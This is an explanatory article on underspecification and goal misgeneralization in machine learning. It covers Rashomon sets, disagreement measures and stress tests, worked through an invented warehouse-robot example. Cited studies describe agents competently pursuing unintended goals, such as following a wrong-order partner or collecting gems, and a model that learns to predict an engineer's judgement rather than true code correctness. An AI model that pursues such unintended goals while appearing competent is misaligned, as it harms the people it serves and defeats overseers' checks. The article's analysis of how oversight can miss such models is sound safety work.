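# Telling harmful underspecification from harmless indifference when equally good models disagree

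## Equally good models that act differently

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on examples, measuring its error, and using an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce that error. Many different settings of the weights can reach the same low error. Models with different settings then agree on inputs that resemble the examples but can behave quite differently on other inputs. Some of these differences show that a model has learned the wrong thing, while others concern choices that nobody has reason to care about. Telling these two kinds of difference apart is an open problem in machine learning and AI safety.

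### Training, testing and chance

Developers usually split their examples at random into two parts, train the model on one, and test it on the other, held-out part. A model that has only memorised its training examples fails this test. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same training distribution, meaning the kinds of input, with their frequencies, that the developers' way of collecting examples produces. A good held-out score is therefore evidence that the model will do well on new inputs of the same kinds in the same proportions, but it doesn't support the same prediction for off-distribution inputs, which the training distribution never or almost never produces.

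More data from the same distribution cannot change this. If a model has a perfect record and we change its behaviour on one input that the training distribution never produces, its training and held-out error stay the same, as would its error on a billion further examples from that distribution. Both models fit the data equally well, so the choice between them must depend on something other than the data.

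In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training and held-out pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify all of these pictures correctly: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network did very well on the held-out pictures, but when the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because it had learned position. A feature like position, which predicts the right answer in training but not in general, is called a shortcut.

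Most people would expect the network to learn shape, but the training pictures contain no evidence for shape over position. The network's design determined which rule it learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it processes every region of a picture in the same way. Researchers call a model's built-in assumptions, taken together, its inductive bias. Very large datasets do not solve the problem either, because cows mostly stand on grass in large photo collections as well as small ones, and "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently".

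Chance can also make equally good models act differently. Every training run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, gives the seed as its example of an arbitrary choice. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the seed. The six word error rates were within 0.04 points of one another on held-out audiobook speech but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the best score on audiobook speech had the worst score on Common Voice. All six runs started from identical weights,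 so the seed could affect the results only through the order of the examples and through dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training. A model four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a spread of 0.06 points on audiobook speech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, so the data gives no basis for choosing between them. Underspecification is a property of the procedure and does not by itself mean that the resulting model is faulty.

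Misgeneralization is a fault in the model. The model behaves competently on new inputs but follows a rule other than the intended one, though both rules fit the training data. Its competence distinguishes misgeneralization from ordinary breakdown. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned alongside an expert bot that always did so. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully round every obstacle and kept following the bot, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It had learned to follow its partner, and it scored far below the score of about zero it would have got by standing still.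 The training feedback had been correct throughout, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly lists goal misgeneralization separately from the case in which developers give a model a faulty goal.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general result about when this can happen in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose two goals call for the same best behaviour on all the training inputs, but on some other inputs the best behaviour for one goal is very bad by the standard of the other. Then a training procedure that may return any model fully capable on the training inputs may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. In their example, a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. "Is this code correct?" and "would this engineer call it correct?" have the same answers in training,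 but the answers differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find.

The result is that training may return such a model, with no estimate of how likely that is. It also applies only if the two goals diverge in a way that causes serious harm. Two models can act differently on many inputs without meeting that condition.

### An invented warehouse

This example and its figures are invented. A company trains a robot to carry goods through a warehouse, stopping for people and going around pillars. Everyone in the warehouse wears a yellow vest, and there are no unworn vests. Every pillar stands against a wall or a rack, so the robot can pass it on only one side. The company trains three models, changing only the random seed between runs.

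| Model | Stops for | Passes free-standing pillars on | Errors on training and held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | people | the left | none |
| B | yellow vests | the left | none |
| C | people | the right | none |

All three have a perfect record because, in this building, "person" and "yellow vest" apply to the same encounters and the pillars leave only one side open. Another million encounters from the same building would not break the tie.

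The company then sends the robot to a second warehouse. Out of 10,000 encounters there, 4,000 are with free-standing pillars, which the robot can pass equally well on either side, and 10 are with people who wear no vest. The remaining 5,990 resemble the training data. Models A and C disagree at every free-standing pillar, or 40% of encounters, while models A and B disagree only about the ten people without vests, or 0.1%. An input is a separating input for two models if they agree on the training distribution but behave differently on that input. Free-standing pillars are separating inputs for A and C, and people without vests are separating inputs for A and B.

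The company is the robot's principal, the party whose intentions the model should follow. It wants the robot to stop for every person and doesn't care which side of a pillar the robot passes. So the 40% disagreement between A and C doesn't matter, but the 0.1% disagreement between A and B endangers ten people. B has learned a shortcut, and it misgeneralizes when it drives smoothly on towards someone without a vest. C differs from A only on a choice the company left open.

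An overseer (someone charged with checking the model) who focuses on the most frequent disagreements will look in the wrong place. If the overseer can compare only B and C, there are 4,010 encounters on which the models disagree. In a random sample of 100 of these, there is about a 78% chance that none of the ten people appear and the overseer reviews only pillars. The behaviour of the three models also doesn't show that the vest is the feature that matters, because that depends on what the company wants and on what a collision does to a person.

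### How the question took shape

Researchers knew before deep learning that several good models can fit the same data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people testify about one incident, report the same facts and tell very different stories. His simplest illustration was the search for the best equation with five variables out of thirty. There are about 140,000 candidates, and often many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest but differ in which variables matter. He also ran one small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. The term "Rashomon set", for all the models of a given class whose error is close to the best, comes from this paper's name for the effect. Breiman was troubled by the problem this poses for explanation, since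 a scientist who reads one such equation as a description of nature has no good answer to a colleague who holds another.

In artificial intelligence, the same difficulty circulated as a parable, which Soares (2015) retells in *The Value Learning Problem*. Someone trains a classifier to recognise tanks hidden among trees, using photographs of empty woods from one day and of woods with tanks from the next. The classifier does extremely well, even on the held-out photographs, but poorly on new ones. It had learned to measure brightness, because the first day was sunny and the second cloudy.

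The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on the website Gwern.net, collects versions that contradict one another on nearly every detail. In some the giveaway is the angle of the shadows, in others it is the way a laboratory developed the film, and in others the task is to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed the story as his own in an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By his account, he heard a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks, and stood up to object that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. In Soares's version, the weather is reversed. The star-and-moon network and the six speech models are better evidence that the problem is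 real, but the tank story is still a useful illustration.

Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered a harder case, a system that learns what people value from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. If the good examples show happy people and the bad ones show people suffering, the labels fit "human happiness" and "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness" equally well, and mechanical dolls would satisfy the second. Soares therefore wanted a learner that could find the dimensions about which its training data give little information and ask its operators about them. He called this ambiguity identification and listed it as an open problem.

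Soares saw that there are far too many such dimensions to ask about them all. A learner might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and not ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers had lost interest. The training examples do leave wind and elevation open, but like the pillars, they matter little. People can easily see that brains matter more than altitude, but a learner couldn't work that out just by counting what the data leave open. Soares suggested studying how humans learn concepts from very few examples, and looking for a compact criterion that would pick out the ambiguities worth raising, but he didn't develop either idea.

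Yudkowsky (2015), in a short unfinished note, *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, distinguished identifying inductive ambiguities from the similar task of asking a person to label the cases a learner finds hardest to place. Computer scientists already had many methods for the second task. An inductive ambiguity exists when more than one simple concept fits the data and it is unclear which the user intended. Given a strawberry, an apple and a cherry, all red, as against a yellow carrot, the concept could be "red fruits" or "red objects". Yudkowsky imagined applying one of the existing labelling methods to the tank photographs. The learner would probably hit on brightness first, because it is a very simple concept. It would then generate random patches of pixels of middling brightness and ask the user about those. The user, with no idea what was going on, would answer "not a tank" every time,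 and the learner would conclude that tanks require really bright pictures.

Those answers are all true, but they refine the wrong concept. Asking about cases at the edge of a concept assumes that the concept is roughly right. Noticing that a second concept would also have fitted the data is a separate task. In the warehouse, model B's questions could cover faded vests and orange vests for months without ever including a person without a vest.

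In a comment on Arbital, the website that hosted the note, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that noticing ambiguity would be the hard part. He thought a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say when shown two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar image. The open question, in his view, was how to motivate a system to ask when people would want it to. This is plausible for tanks and clouds, but it assumes that people have preferences about being asked and that the system can use those preferences to rank wind below brains.

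Since then, the statistical and safety literatures have moved closer together. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a set of equally good models matters only where swapping one for another changes real-world outcomes, and that conflicting predictions are "not inherently bad". *From Underspecification to Alignment* (2026), a tutorial at AAAI, a large AI conference, went further and presented the surplus of good models as an opportunity to select the one that best matches the preferences of users or society. It left large language models among the open problems. On the safety side, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict an agent's off-distribution behaviour from its training history and its behaviour on familiar inputs. Its agents learn to pursue one goal object, or two different ones in succession, and a model with only a few parameters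 fits their final preferences.

Even a perfect forecast of that kind would list cases involving pillars alongside cases involving people. The warehouse robot's overseer would know all 4,010 inputs on which the candidate models disagree, but would still need a way to tell which disagreements deserve attention.

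## How disagreement among equally good models is measured

The overseer of the warehouse robot had three models to compare, but a real training procedure can produce far more. Any measure of their disagreement depends on which models are compared, so researchers first decide which ones count as equally good and then count the conflicts among them.

### The Rashomon set and what it depends on

For a class of models H, the Rashomon set is

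R = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε }

Here L(h) is the error of model h on some evaluation data, h₀ is a reference model, usually the best one available, and ε is the tolerance. The set contains every model in the class whose error is at most the reference model's error plus ε.

Hsu and du Pin Calmon (2022) note in *Rashomon Capacity* that the set of equally good models depends on the model class, the tolerance and the data. The model class limits which rules a model can follow. For example, a set of convolutional networks trained on the star-and-moon pictures contains no model that relies on position.

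They suggest basing the tolerance on the uncertainty in the test score, admitting every model whose error is no higher than the top of a confidence interval around the lowest measured error. The interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n test examples, so four times as much test data roughly halves the tolerance. They reason that developers who could show that one classifier was the most accurate would be justified in using it. But more data from the first warehouse can't remove model B, the robot that stops only for yellow vests, because B makes no errors there.

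Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, found that the amount of disagreement also varied considerably with the error measure used to define the set of near-best models. They studied models that predict risks in medicine, lending and criminal justice, and used three measures: training loss, how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and how closely its predicted risks match observed frequencies.

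The second warehouse shows how tolerance, error measure and data interact. Suppose the company labels all 10,000 encounters there and accepts either side at a pillar. Model B, the dangerous one, now makes ten errors, an error rate of 0.1%, so it stays in the set with a tolerance of one percentage point. Suppose instead that the labeler always writes "left" at pillars out of habit. Model C, which passes on the right, then has an error rate of 40% and drops out even though it is harmless, while Model B stays in.

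Ganesh and colleagues propose a broader definition that would help here. Models belong to the same set only if they perform similarly on each of several metrics, each with its own threshold. The company could exclude B by adding a metric for stopping at people and allowing no errors on it. This would work only if someone thought to include people without vests in the evaluation.

### Counting conflicts across a dataset

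Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced the two most common measures. Take a reference model h₀ and n inputs, and let d(h, x) be 1 if model h and the reference model give different answers on input x, and 0 if they give the same answer. Then

ambiguity = (1/n) × the sum over all inputs x of [ the maximum of d(h, x) over all h in R ]

discrepancy = the maximum over all h in R of [ (1/n) × the sum of d(h, x) over all inputs x ]

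Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference model. Discrepancy is the share of answers that would change if the developers replaced the reference model with the model in the set that differs from it most. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average, so discrepancy is never larger than ambiguity.

A single rival model can change far fewer predictions than all the rivals do together. Marx and his co-authors tested linear classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants used to predict reoffending. According to *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020), which summarises their results, a model with only 1% less accuracy than the reference could disagree with it on over 17% of predictions, while 44% of predictions depended on which model the developers chose. The second figure is larger because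 different rivals change different people's predictions.

In the second warehouse, with model A as the reference, at least one other model differs from A at 4,000 pillars and in front of ten people, so ambiguity is 4,010 out of 10,000, or 40.1%. Model C differs from A the most, but only at the pillars, so discrepancy is 40%.

| Models in the set | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40.1% | 40% |
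| A and C | 40% | 40% |
| A and B | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Removing B, the only model that endangers anyone, lowers ambiguity by 0.1 percentage points and leaves discrepancy unchanged, while removing the harmless C lowers both measures to 0.1%. Engineers could therefore meet a company target for either measure by teaching every robot to pass pillars on the left, even though B would still drive at people.

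Averages also hide which groups the models disagree about most. In data on rearrest, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. A single figure for the whole dataset would have hidden these differences, though they don't by themselves show that anyone is treated unfairly. Splitting the warehouse data by whether people wear vests would give an ambiguity of 100% for those without them, but the overseer would first have to know to split by vests.

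### Measuring conflict on a single input

Other measures give each input its own score, so that an overseer can rank inputs for review. The simplest is pairwise disagreement. With K models in the set, it is

D(x) = (number of pairs of models that answer differently on x) ÷ (K(K − 1)/2)

Models A, B and C form three pairs. At a free-standing pillar, C disagrees with A and B, so two of the three pairs conflict and the score is 2/3. In front of a person without a vest, B disagrees with A and C, and the score is again 2/3. All 4,010 separating inputs tie for the highest score.

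With more models, harmless disagreements can rank above harmful ones instead of tying with them. Suppose the company trains 100 robots. Half pass pillars on the left and half on the right, and only one has learned to look for vests. At each pillar, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs of robots conflict, for a score of about 51%. In front of each person without a vest, only 99 pairs conflict, for a score of 2%. An overseer who worked down the ranking would reach the people after 4,000 pillars.

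Hsu and du Pin Calmon designed Rashomon capacity for models that output probabilities. They observed that counting final answers can exaggerate a conflict. If one model gives a class a probability of 49% and another gives it 51%, their answers are opposite although the models hardly differ. Capacity measures how widely the probabilities themselves are spread:

capacity(x) = 2^C(x), where C(x) = max over P of min over q of [ the average of KL(h(x), q) over models h, weighted by P ]

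In this formula, h(x) is the list of probabilities that model h gives to the possible classes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one list of probabilities is from another. For any weighting P of the models, q is the compromise list with the smallest average divergence from the models' lists. The formula uses the weighting that makes this smallest average as large as possible. The result is 1 if all the models give identical probabilities, and it equals the number of classes if, for every class, some model is certain of that class. Adding models to the set never reduces the result.

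Hsu and du Pin Calmon give an example that compares two small sets of models on a question with two classes. In one set, three models give the first class probabilities of 45%, 50% and 60%. In the other, two models give it 85% and 10%. The formula gives a capacity of about 1.01 for the three models and 1.37 for the two. The larger set has the smaller capacity, as it should, because its models disagree less. Hsu and du Pin Calmon acknowledge that the number can look small even when the conflict is severe. In this example, a reader might not guess that 1.37, on a scale from 1 to 2, represents two models with nearly opposite predictions.

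Because the formula uses the weights that maximize conflict, capacity doesn't depend on how many models give each answer. If all 100 robots are certain of their actions, a person without a vest has a capacity of 2, the maximum, even though only one robot would drive on. Capacity is therefore better than pairwise disagreement at detecting a rare bad model. But every pillar also scores 2, so the overseer again faces a 4,010-way tie.

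### Finding the models

All of these formulas require the whole Rashomon set, which is possible to obtain only for simple classes of models. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues computed ambiguity and discrepancy exactly with integer programming, a method of optimising over whole-number choices. For sparse decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm guaranteed to list every tree in the set.

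They also tested four simpler search methods, which produced many duplicate trees and found mostly trees that were not good enough to belong to the set. One of these methods found the provably best tree for each of many random parts of the data. It kept returning either the same few trees or trees that did well on their own part but missed the threshold on the full dataset.

A neural network has too many good weight settings to list, so researchers sample them. They usually train the same network many times with different random seeds. Another method takes less compute: train the network once, then apply dropout with different random patterns, each of which yields a slightly different model.

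Hsu and du Pin Calmon instead search directly for models that conflict. For a given input and class, they start from a trained network and adjust its weights step by step to raise the probability it gives to that class, stopping when the network's error passes the tolerance. Repeating this for every class shows roughly how much the answer on that input can vary among good models. They proved that, for any one input, no more models than there are classes are needed to reach the full capacity. On datasets about income, reoffending, school mathematics and small photographs, this search found higher capacities than training 100 networks from different seeds did. Across the whole COMPAS dataset, 10 networks chosen for their conflicts reproduced most of the variation among 163.

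The search has two limitations for an overseer. It needs the input in advance, so it can show that some good model would drive at a person without a vest only if the overseer's data already includes such a person. It also shows only that a model exists within the tolerance, not that ordinary training would ever produce it.

Random seeds, by contrast, produce the models that training really returns, but they can miss a rare one. If one run in a hundred yields a robot like B, 25 runs have about a 78% chance of missing it, and 100 runs have about a 37% chance. Ambiguity, discrepancy and capacity never decrease as models are added, so any sample gives a lower bound on them. Pairwise disagreement is an average, so a sample can overestimate or underestimate it.

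Training can also lead every run to the same shortcut. If all 100 robots learned to look for vests, the sample would contain none of the robots in the Rashomon set that stop for people. Every measure would then show complete agreement when a person isn't wearing a vest, which is the case that matters.

### Which random choices drive disagreement

Researchers who have to sample models need to know what to vary. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three random parts of training: the starting weights, the order of the examples and the pattern of dropout. They trained groups of 100 networks in which only one of these changed, and further groups in which all three did. They did this with four batch sizes on three datasets of numerical measurements (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two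 of images. Networks counted as equally good if their accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best in their group, with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

On the numerical datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the most disagreement and the smallest Rashomon sets. Changing the order of the examples or the dropout pattern produced larger sets whose members mostly agreed. Different starting weights spread the networks' accuracy more widely, so fewer came close to the best, but those that did had reached more varied solutions. Varying all three at once gave results close to those for starting weights alone. The number of good models is a poor guide to how much they disagree, because a large set can consist of nearly identical models.

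On the images, the three sources differed much less. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ambiguity reached about 50%, although the networks' accuracies were all close to 86%. So on up to half the photographs, at least one of as many as 100 networks disagreed with the others. This doesn't imply that two typical networks disagree on half of them. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, ambiguity mostly stayed below 20%. Apicella and colleagues used one type of network for the numerical data and another for the images, so they couldn't tell whether the data or the network caused the difference.

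They also compared networks that gave the same answer to the same input, and estimated which features each answer relied on. The features often differed, and on the numerical data they generally overlapped least when the starting weights had varied. Two models can therefore give the same answer to every input while following different rules, as A and B do throughout the first warehouse.

These results matter for anyone who adapts a large pretrained model, because every copy begins from nearly the same weights. Ginjala and colleagues' six speech models began from identical weights and still behaved differently on a new collection of recordings. If starting weights are also the strongest source of variation in models of that size, which nobody has shown, then experiments that compare adapted copies of one pretrained model leave out that source and understate how differently an equally good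 model could behave.

### How well a small sample stands in for the whole set

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested how few models a developer needs to measure disagreement. They gave each case a conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority, which runs from 0 to 0.5. They first built artificial data in which half the points lay where two classes overlapped completely, so the correct conflict ratio there was 0.5. Ten thousand decision trees trained on the same 8,000 examples, with different settings and seeds, badly underestimated the conflict. A set of 200 trees, each trained on its own random draw of 800 examples, came close to the correct ratio.

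Employment data from an American census survey gave a similar result with groups of 253 trees. Nearly every way of varying the training data uncovered more conflict than varying seeds and settings alone, and drawing random samples of the examples worked best overall. The best tree was right about 78% of the time, but the tolerance in these experiments was loose enough to admit trees that were right only 68% of the time, which few developers would call equally good.

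Frohnapfel and colleagues' most informative test compared a small sample with a complete list. On a simplified version of COMPAS, TreeFARMS found more than two million trees in the Rashomon set, with an ambiguity of 52.04%. A varied sample of 500 trees gave 47.99%, which is 92% of the true figure and good evidence that a sample's variety matters more than its size. But the sample still missed conflicts affecting about 4% of the people. In the second warehouse, the ten people without vests are only 0.1% of encounters, so a sample could be this accurate overall and miss all of them. The researchers accordingly warn that a conflict ratio of zero may reflect a poor sample.

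The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to document the systems' accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that Articles 11, 13 and 15, together with Annex IV, require information about performance for individual people, and that conflict ratios are one way to supply it. They recommend that providers give customers a tool to compute the ratio for everyone a system assesses, and that a human review the contested cases. They accept that the advice to customers goes beyond what the Act requires.

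The legal argument is open to question. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for "specific persons or groups of persons", and Article 13 uses the same phrase but adds "when appropriate", so a provider could plausibly comply by reporting figures for groups alone. There is time to settle this, since an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Whatever the law requires, the conflict ratio has a practical advantage. The robot's overseer could compute it on the first day in the second warehouse, without knowing the correct answers.

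### Adding small changes to the input

Equally good models may agree on one input but disagree on a nearly identical one. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) gives the example of a university that uses ten equally good models to assess applicants. All ten accept Alice, and they would still accept her if her grade average were 0.01 higher or lower. All ten also accept Mary, but they split five to five on Mike, whose average is 0.01 below hers. A measure calculated from one input at a time gives Alice and Mary the same perfect score, although Mary's result depends on a difference too small to mean anything.

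Their method creates slight variations of each input and asks every model about each one. In their experiments, 25 decision trees classified 100 points, made up of the original and 99 variations on it. From the resulting table of 2,500 answers they compute two scores, both corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Model-space consistency is the extent to which the models agree with one another, and feature-space consistency is the extent to which each model keeps to one answer across the variations. A threshold of 0.5 on each score gives four quadrants:

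| | Each model keeps its answer nearby | Models change their answers nearby |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | Robust prediction | The input lies on a boundary that the models share |
| **Models disagree** | The models draw the boundary in different places | Both kinds of instability |

Cases in different quadrants may need different remedies. In data on heart failure, all the patients with uncertain predictions were on a shared boundary, which suggests they are borderline cases that a doctor should examine. In ratings of wine, the middle scores of 5, 6 and 7 showed both kinds of instability, perhaps because human tasters do not apply those grades consistently. The extra score was less useful for deciding which cases to set aside. Across 32 datasets, the combined ranking did somewhat better on average than pairwise agreement alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

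Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine the same two concerns in one number. They use an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task and consulted together, and compute

consistency(x) = | average probability − ½ | − average change in each model's probability when x changes slightly

The first term, the ensemble margin, is large when the averaged prediction is far from the boundary between two classes. The second term penalizes models whose predictions shift under small changes. Inputs that score below a chosen threshold go to a human reviewer.

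They tested this with language models adapted to four tasks, keeping 100 good models for each. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, a single model let about 40% of its errors through without review. Ensembles of three let through about 25%, and the full pool about 15%. Ensembles of ten achieved most of the improvement, but also sent more correct predictions to reviewers than a single model did. Some errors still got through because models can agree on a wrong answer, which limits how well disagreement can warn of error.

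Banerjee and colleagues also proved that an input with a high score under the average of the whole Rashomon set will, with high probability, score almost as high in a random ensemble. The chance that it won't falls exponentially as the numbers of models and small changes grow. The guarantee requires, among other things, that every model in the set give nearly the same probability on that input. It therefore doesn't cover an input on which most models agree but one differs sharply, as a single robot like B would when facing a person without a vest.

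Suppose 99 of the 100 robots give a 99% probability to stopping for a person without a vest, one gives 1%, and small shifts in position don't change these probabilities. The score is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5, so the case doesn't go to a reviewer. That is acceptable if the company deploys the whole ensemble, because the ensemble would stop. But the score is also 0.48 if 99 robots would drive on and one would stop, and then the ensemble would drive on. The robots split evenly on the pillars, so those cases score close to zero and take up the reviewer's time.

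RAD would be no better at separating the two kinds of input for the original three models. The robots disagree about which side of a pillar to pass on and about what to do in front of a person without a vest. In both cases, each robot sticks to its own choice when the pillar or person moves by a centimetre, so both inputs belong in the quadrant for models that draw the boundary in different places.

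### What the predictions leave out

Every measure described here uses only the models' predictions, and no such measure can show which disagreements are harmful. Suppose that in another building the ten people are projections in a safety display, so the robot can pass through them safely, but passing any pillar on the right would send it down a stairwell. The three models would behave as before, so every measure would keep the same value, even though model C would now be the dangerous one and model B harmless.

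Among other things, these measures don't show whether a difference changes any outcome. If one robot gives stopping a probability of 60% and another gives it 95%, the capacity rises above 1 even though both robots stop. At a pillar the robots act differently, but the goods arrive either way. The definition by Ganesh and colleagues can account for outcomes. Under it, two models exhibit multiplicity if they perform equally well but differ by more than a set threshold on another measure that the developer chooses. If the developer chooses the number of people the robot fails to stop for, A and C count as the same.

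The measure also leaves out how much harm each conflict could do. Even among differences that change an outcome, a scratched rack and an injured worker each count as one conflict. Weighting conflicts by potential harm would put the ten people ahead of the 4,000 pillars, but the company would have to supply the weights.

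## When disagreement shows a failure to learn what was meant

Using measures of disagreement, the warehouse robot's overseer got a list of 4,010 inputs but no way to rank the ten involving people above the 4,000 involving pillars. A definition that separates harmful underspecification from harmless indifference has to include what the principal wants on each input and how bad it would be if the model did something else.

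### Four conditions

The working definition used here doesn't come from any one paper. It counts a case as harmful underspecification if all four of these conditions hold for some of the models that a developer could have trained:

1. The models are equally good on held-out data.
2. They behave differently on an input that can occur where the principal will use the model.
3. The principal's intention for that input is settled.
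4. At least one of the models violates that intention, at a cost to the principal or to someone else.

A(x) is the set of behaviours that the principal accepts on input x. The intention is settled if every behaviour is either clearly in the set or clearly outside it. A model h violates the intention if h(x) lies outside A(x). In front of a person without a vest, A(x) contains only "stop". Models A and C stop and model B drives on, so all four conditions hold. At a free-standing pillar, A(x) contains "left" and "right". The company's intention is just as settled there, but no model violates it, so the fourth condition fails.

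The definition applies to the training procedure, regardless of which model the developer deploys. If the company picks A by luck, its robots are safe for now, but the next training run could produce B with the same perfect score.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example simple enough to work through by hand. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

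dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. In an invented example, infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues generated artificial case counts from this same model, so the model could not be wrong. Their forecasts of the peak still differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the fitting algorithm's starting value for D. All four conditions hold here: the fits are equally good, the peak will come, the forecaster wants the true number, and a hospital that prepares for 4.5% when 30% fall ill will run out of beds. Another kind of data, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious, can show which forecast is right.

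### What each condition rules out

Without the first condition, the definition would include ordinary faults. Suppose the company trains a fourth robot that sometimes fails to stop even for people in vests. The usual test on held-out data would reveal these errors, and the company would discard the robot without needing a special method.

The second condition excludes inputs that will never occur. Almost any two networks respond differently to an image of random noise, so if such images counted, nearly every training procedure would count as harmful. But deciding which inputs can occur is sometimes hard. The managers of the first warehouse, for example, might have sincerely said that nobody ever enters without a vest.

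An experiment with a game-playing agent shows why the third condition matters. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The researchers count this as misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Someone who wanted yellow things would be pleased with the same agent. If nobody has decided whether the agent should collect lines or yellow things, the case is undecided, which is different from nobody minding which it collects.

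The fourth condition excludes the pillars, since no robot there does anything the company rejects. It also requires that the behavior cause some harm. Suppose the company asked for British spelling in the robot's activity log, one model writes "color", and nobody reads the log. That model departs from a settled intention, but an overseer who treated every such departure as harmful would soon have thousands to review.

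### When the training data reward the wrong rule

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, where the wrong rule fits the training distribution better than the intended one. A procedure that minimises error will then favour the wrong rule whatever the seed.

Their example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied strongly on the surgical ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the photographs don't show, the ink carried real information, and a network that ignored it would make more errors on held-out photographs. In a clinic the marks would be missing, because doctors would use the network's result to help them judge a lesion before they marked it.

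The warehouse could have had the same problem. Suppose dust in the first building often hid people from the robot's camera but left their bright vests visible. Model B would then make fewer errors than model A on both training and held-out data. Training would favour B whatever the seed, and a company that chose the robot with the best score would choose the dangerous one. Comparing seeds would not help, so the company would have to change the data or the way it scores the robots.

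The two problems also differ in whether fixing them lowers the held-out score. The company can insist on A without lowering the score if A and B score the same, but not if the dust gives B an advantage.

D'Amour and colleagues found the first pattern in a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day in the records, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time stamps did equally well on held-out data, so the data had allowed the model to rely on time of day even though this didn't improve its score. Where a suspect feature is easy to remove, an overseer can run the same check by retraining without it and seeing whether the held-out score falls.

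### Stress tests

A stress test evaluates a model on inputs designed to check a stated requirement that ordinary held-out data don't check. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds.

| Kind of test | What the tester does | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Splits the ordinary test data by some feature and compares the scores | Compares encounters with tall and short people |
| Shifted | Uses test data from a distribution that differs from training in a chosen way | Scores the robots in the second building |
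| Contrastive | Changes one thing about an input and checks whether the model's answer changes | Shows each robot the same person with and without a vest |

A stratified test in the first building could not expose model B's failure, because everyone in that data wears a vest. A shifted test in the second building would include ten people without vests among 10,000 encounters, so B's average score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. A contrastive test would expose the failure on the first pair of images.

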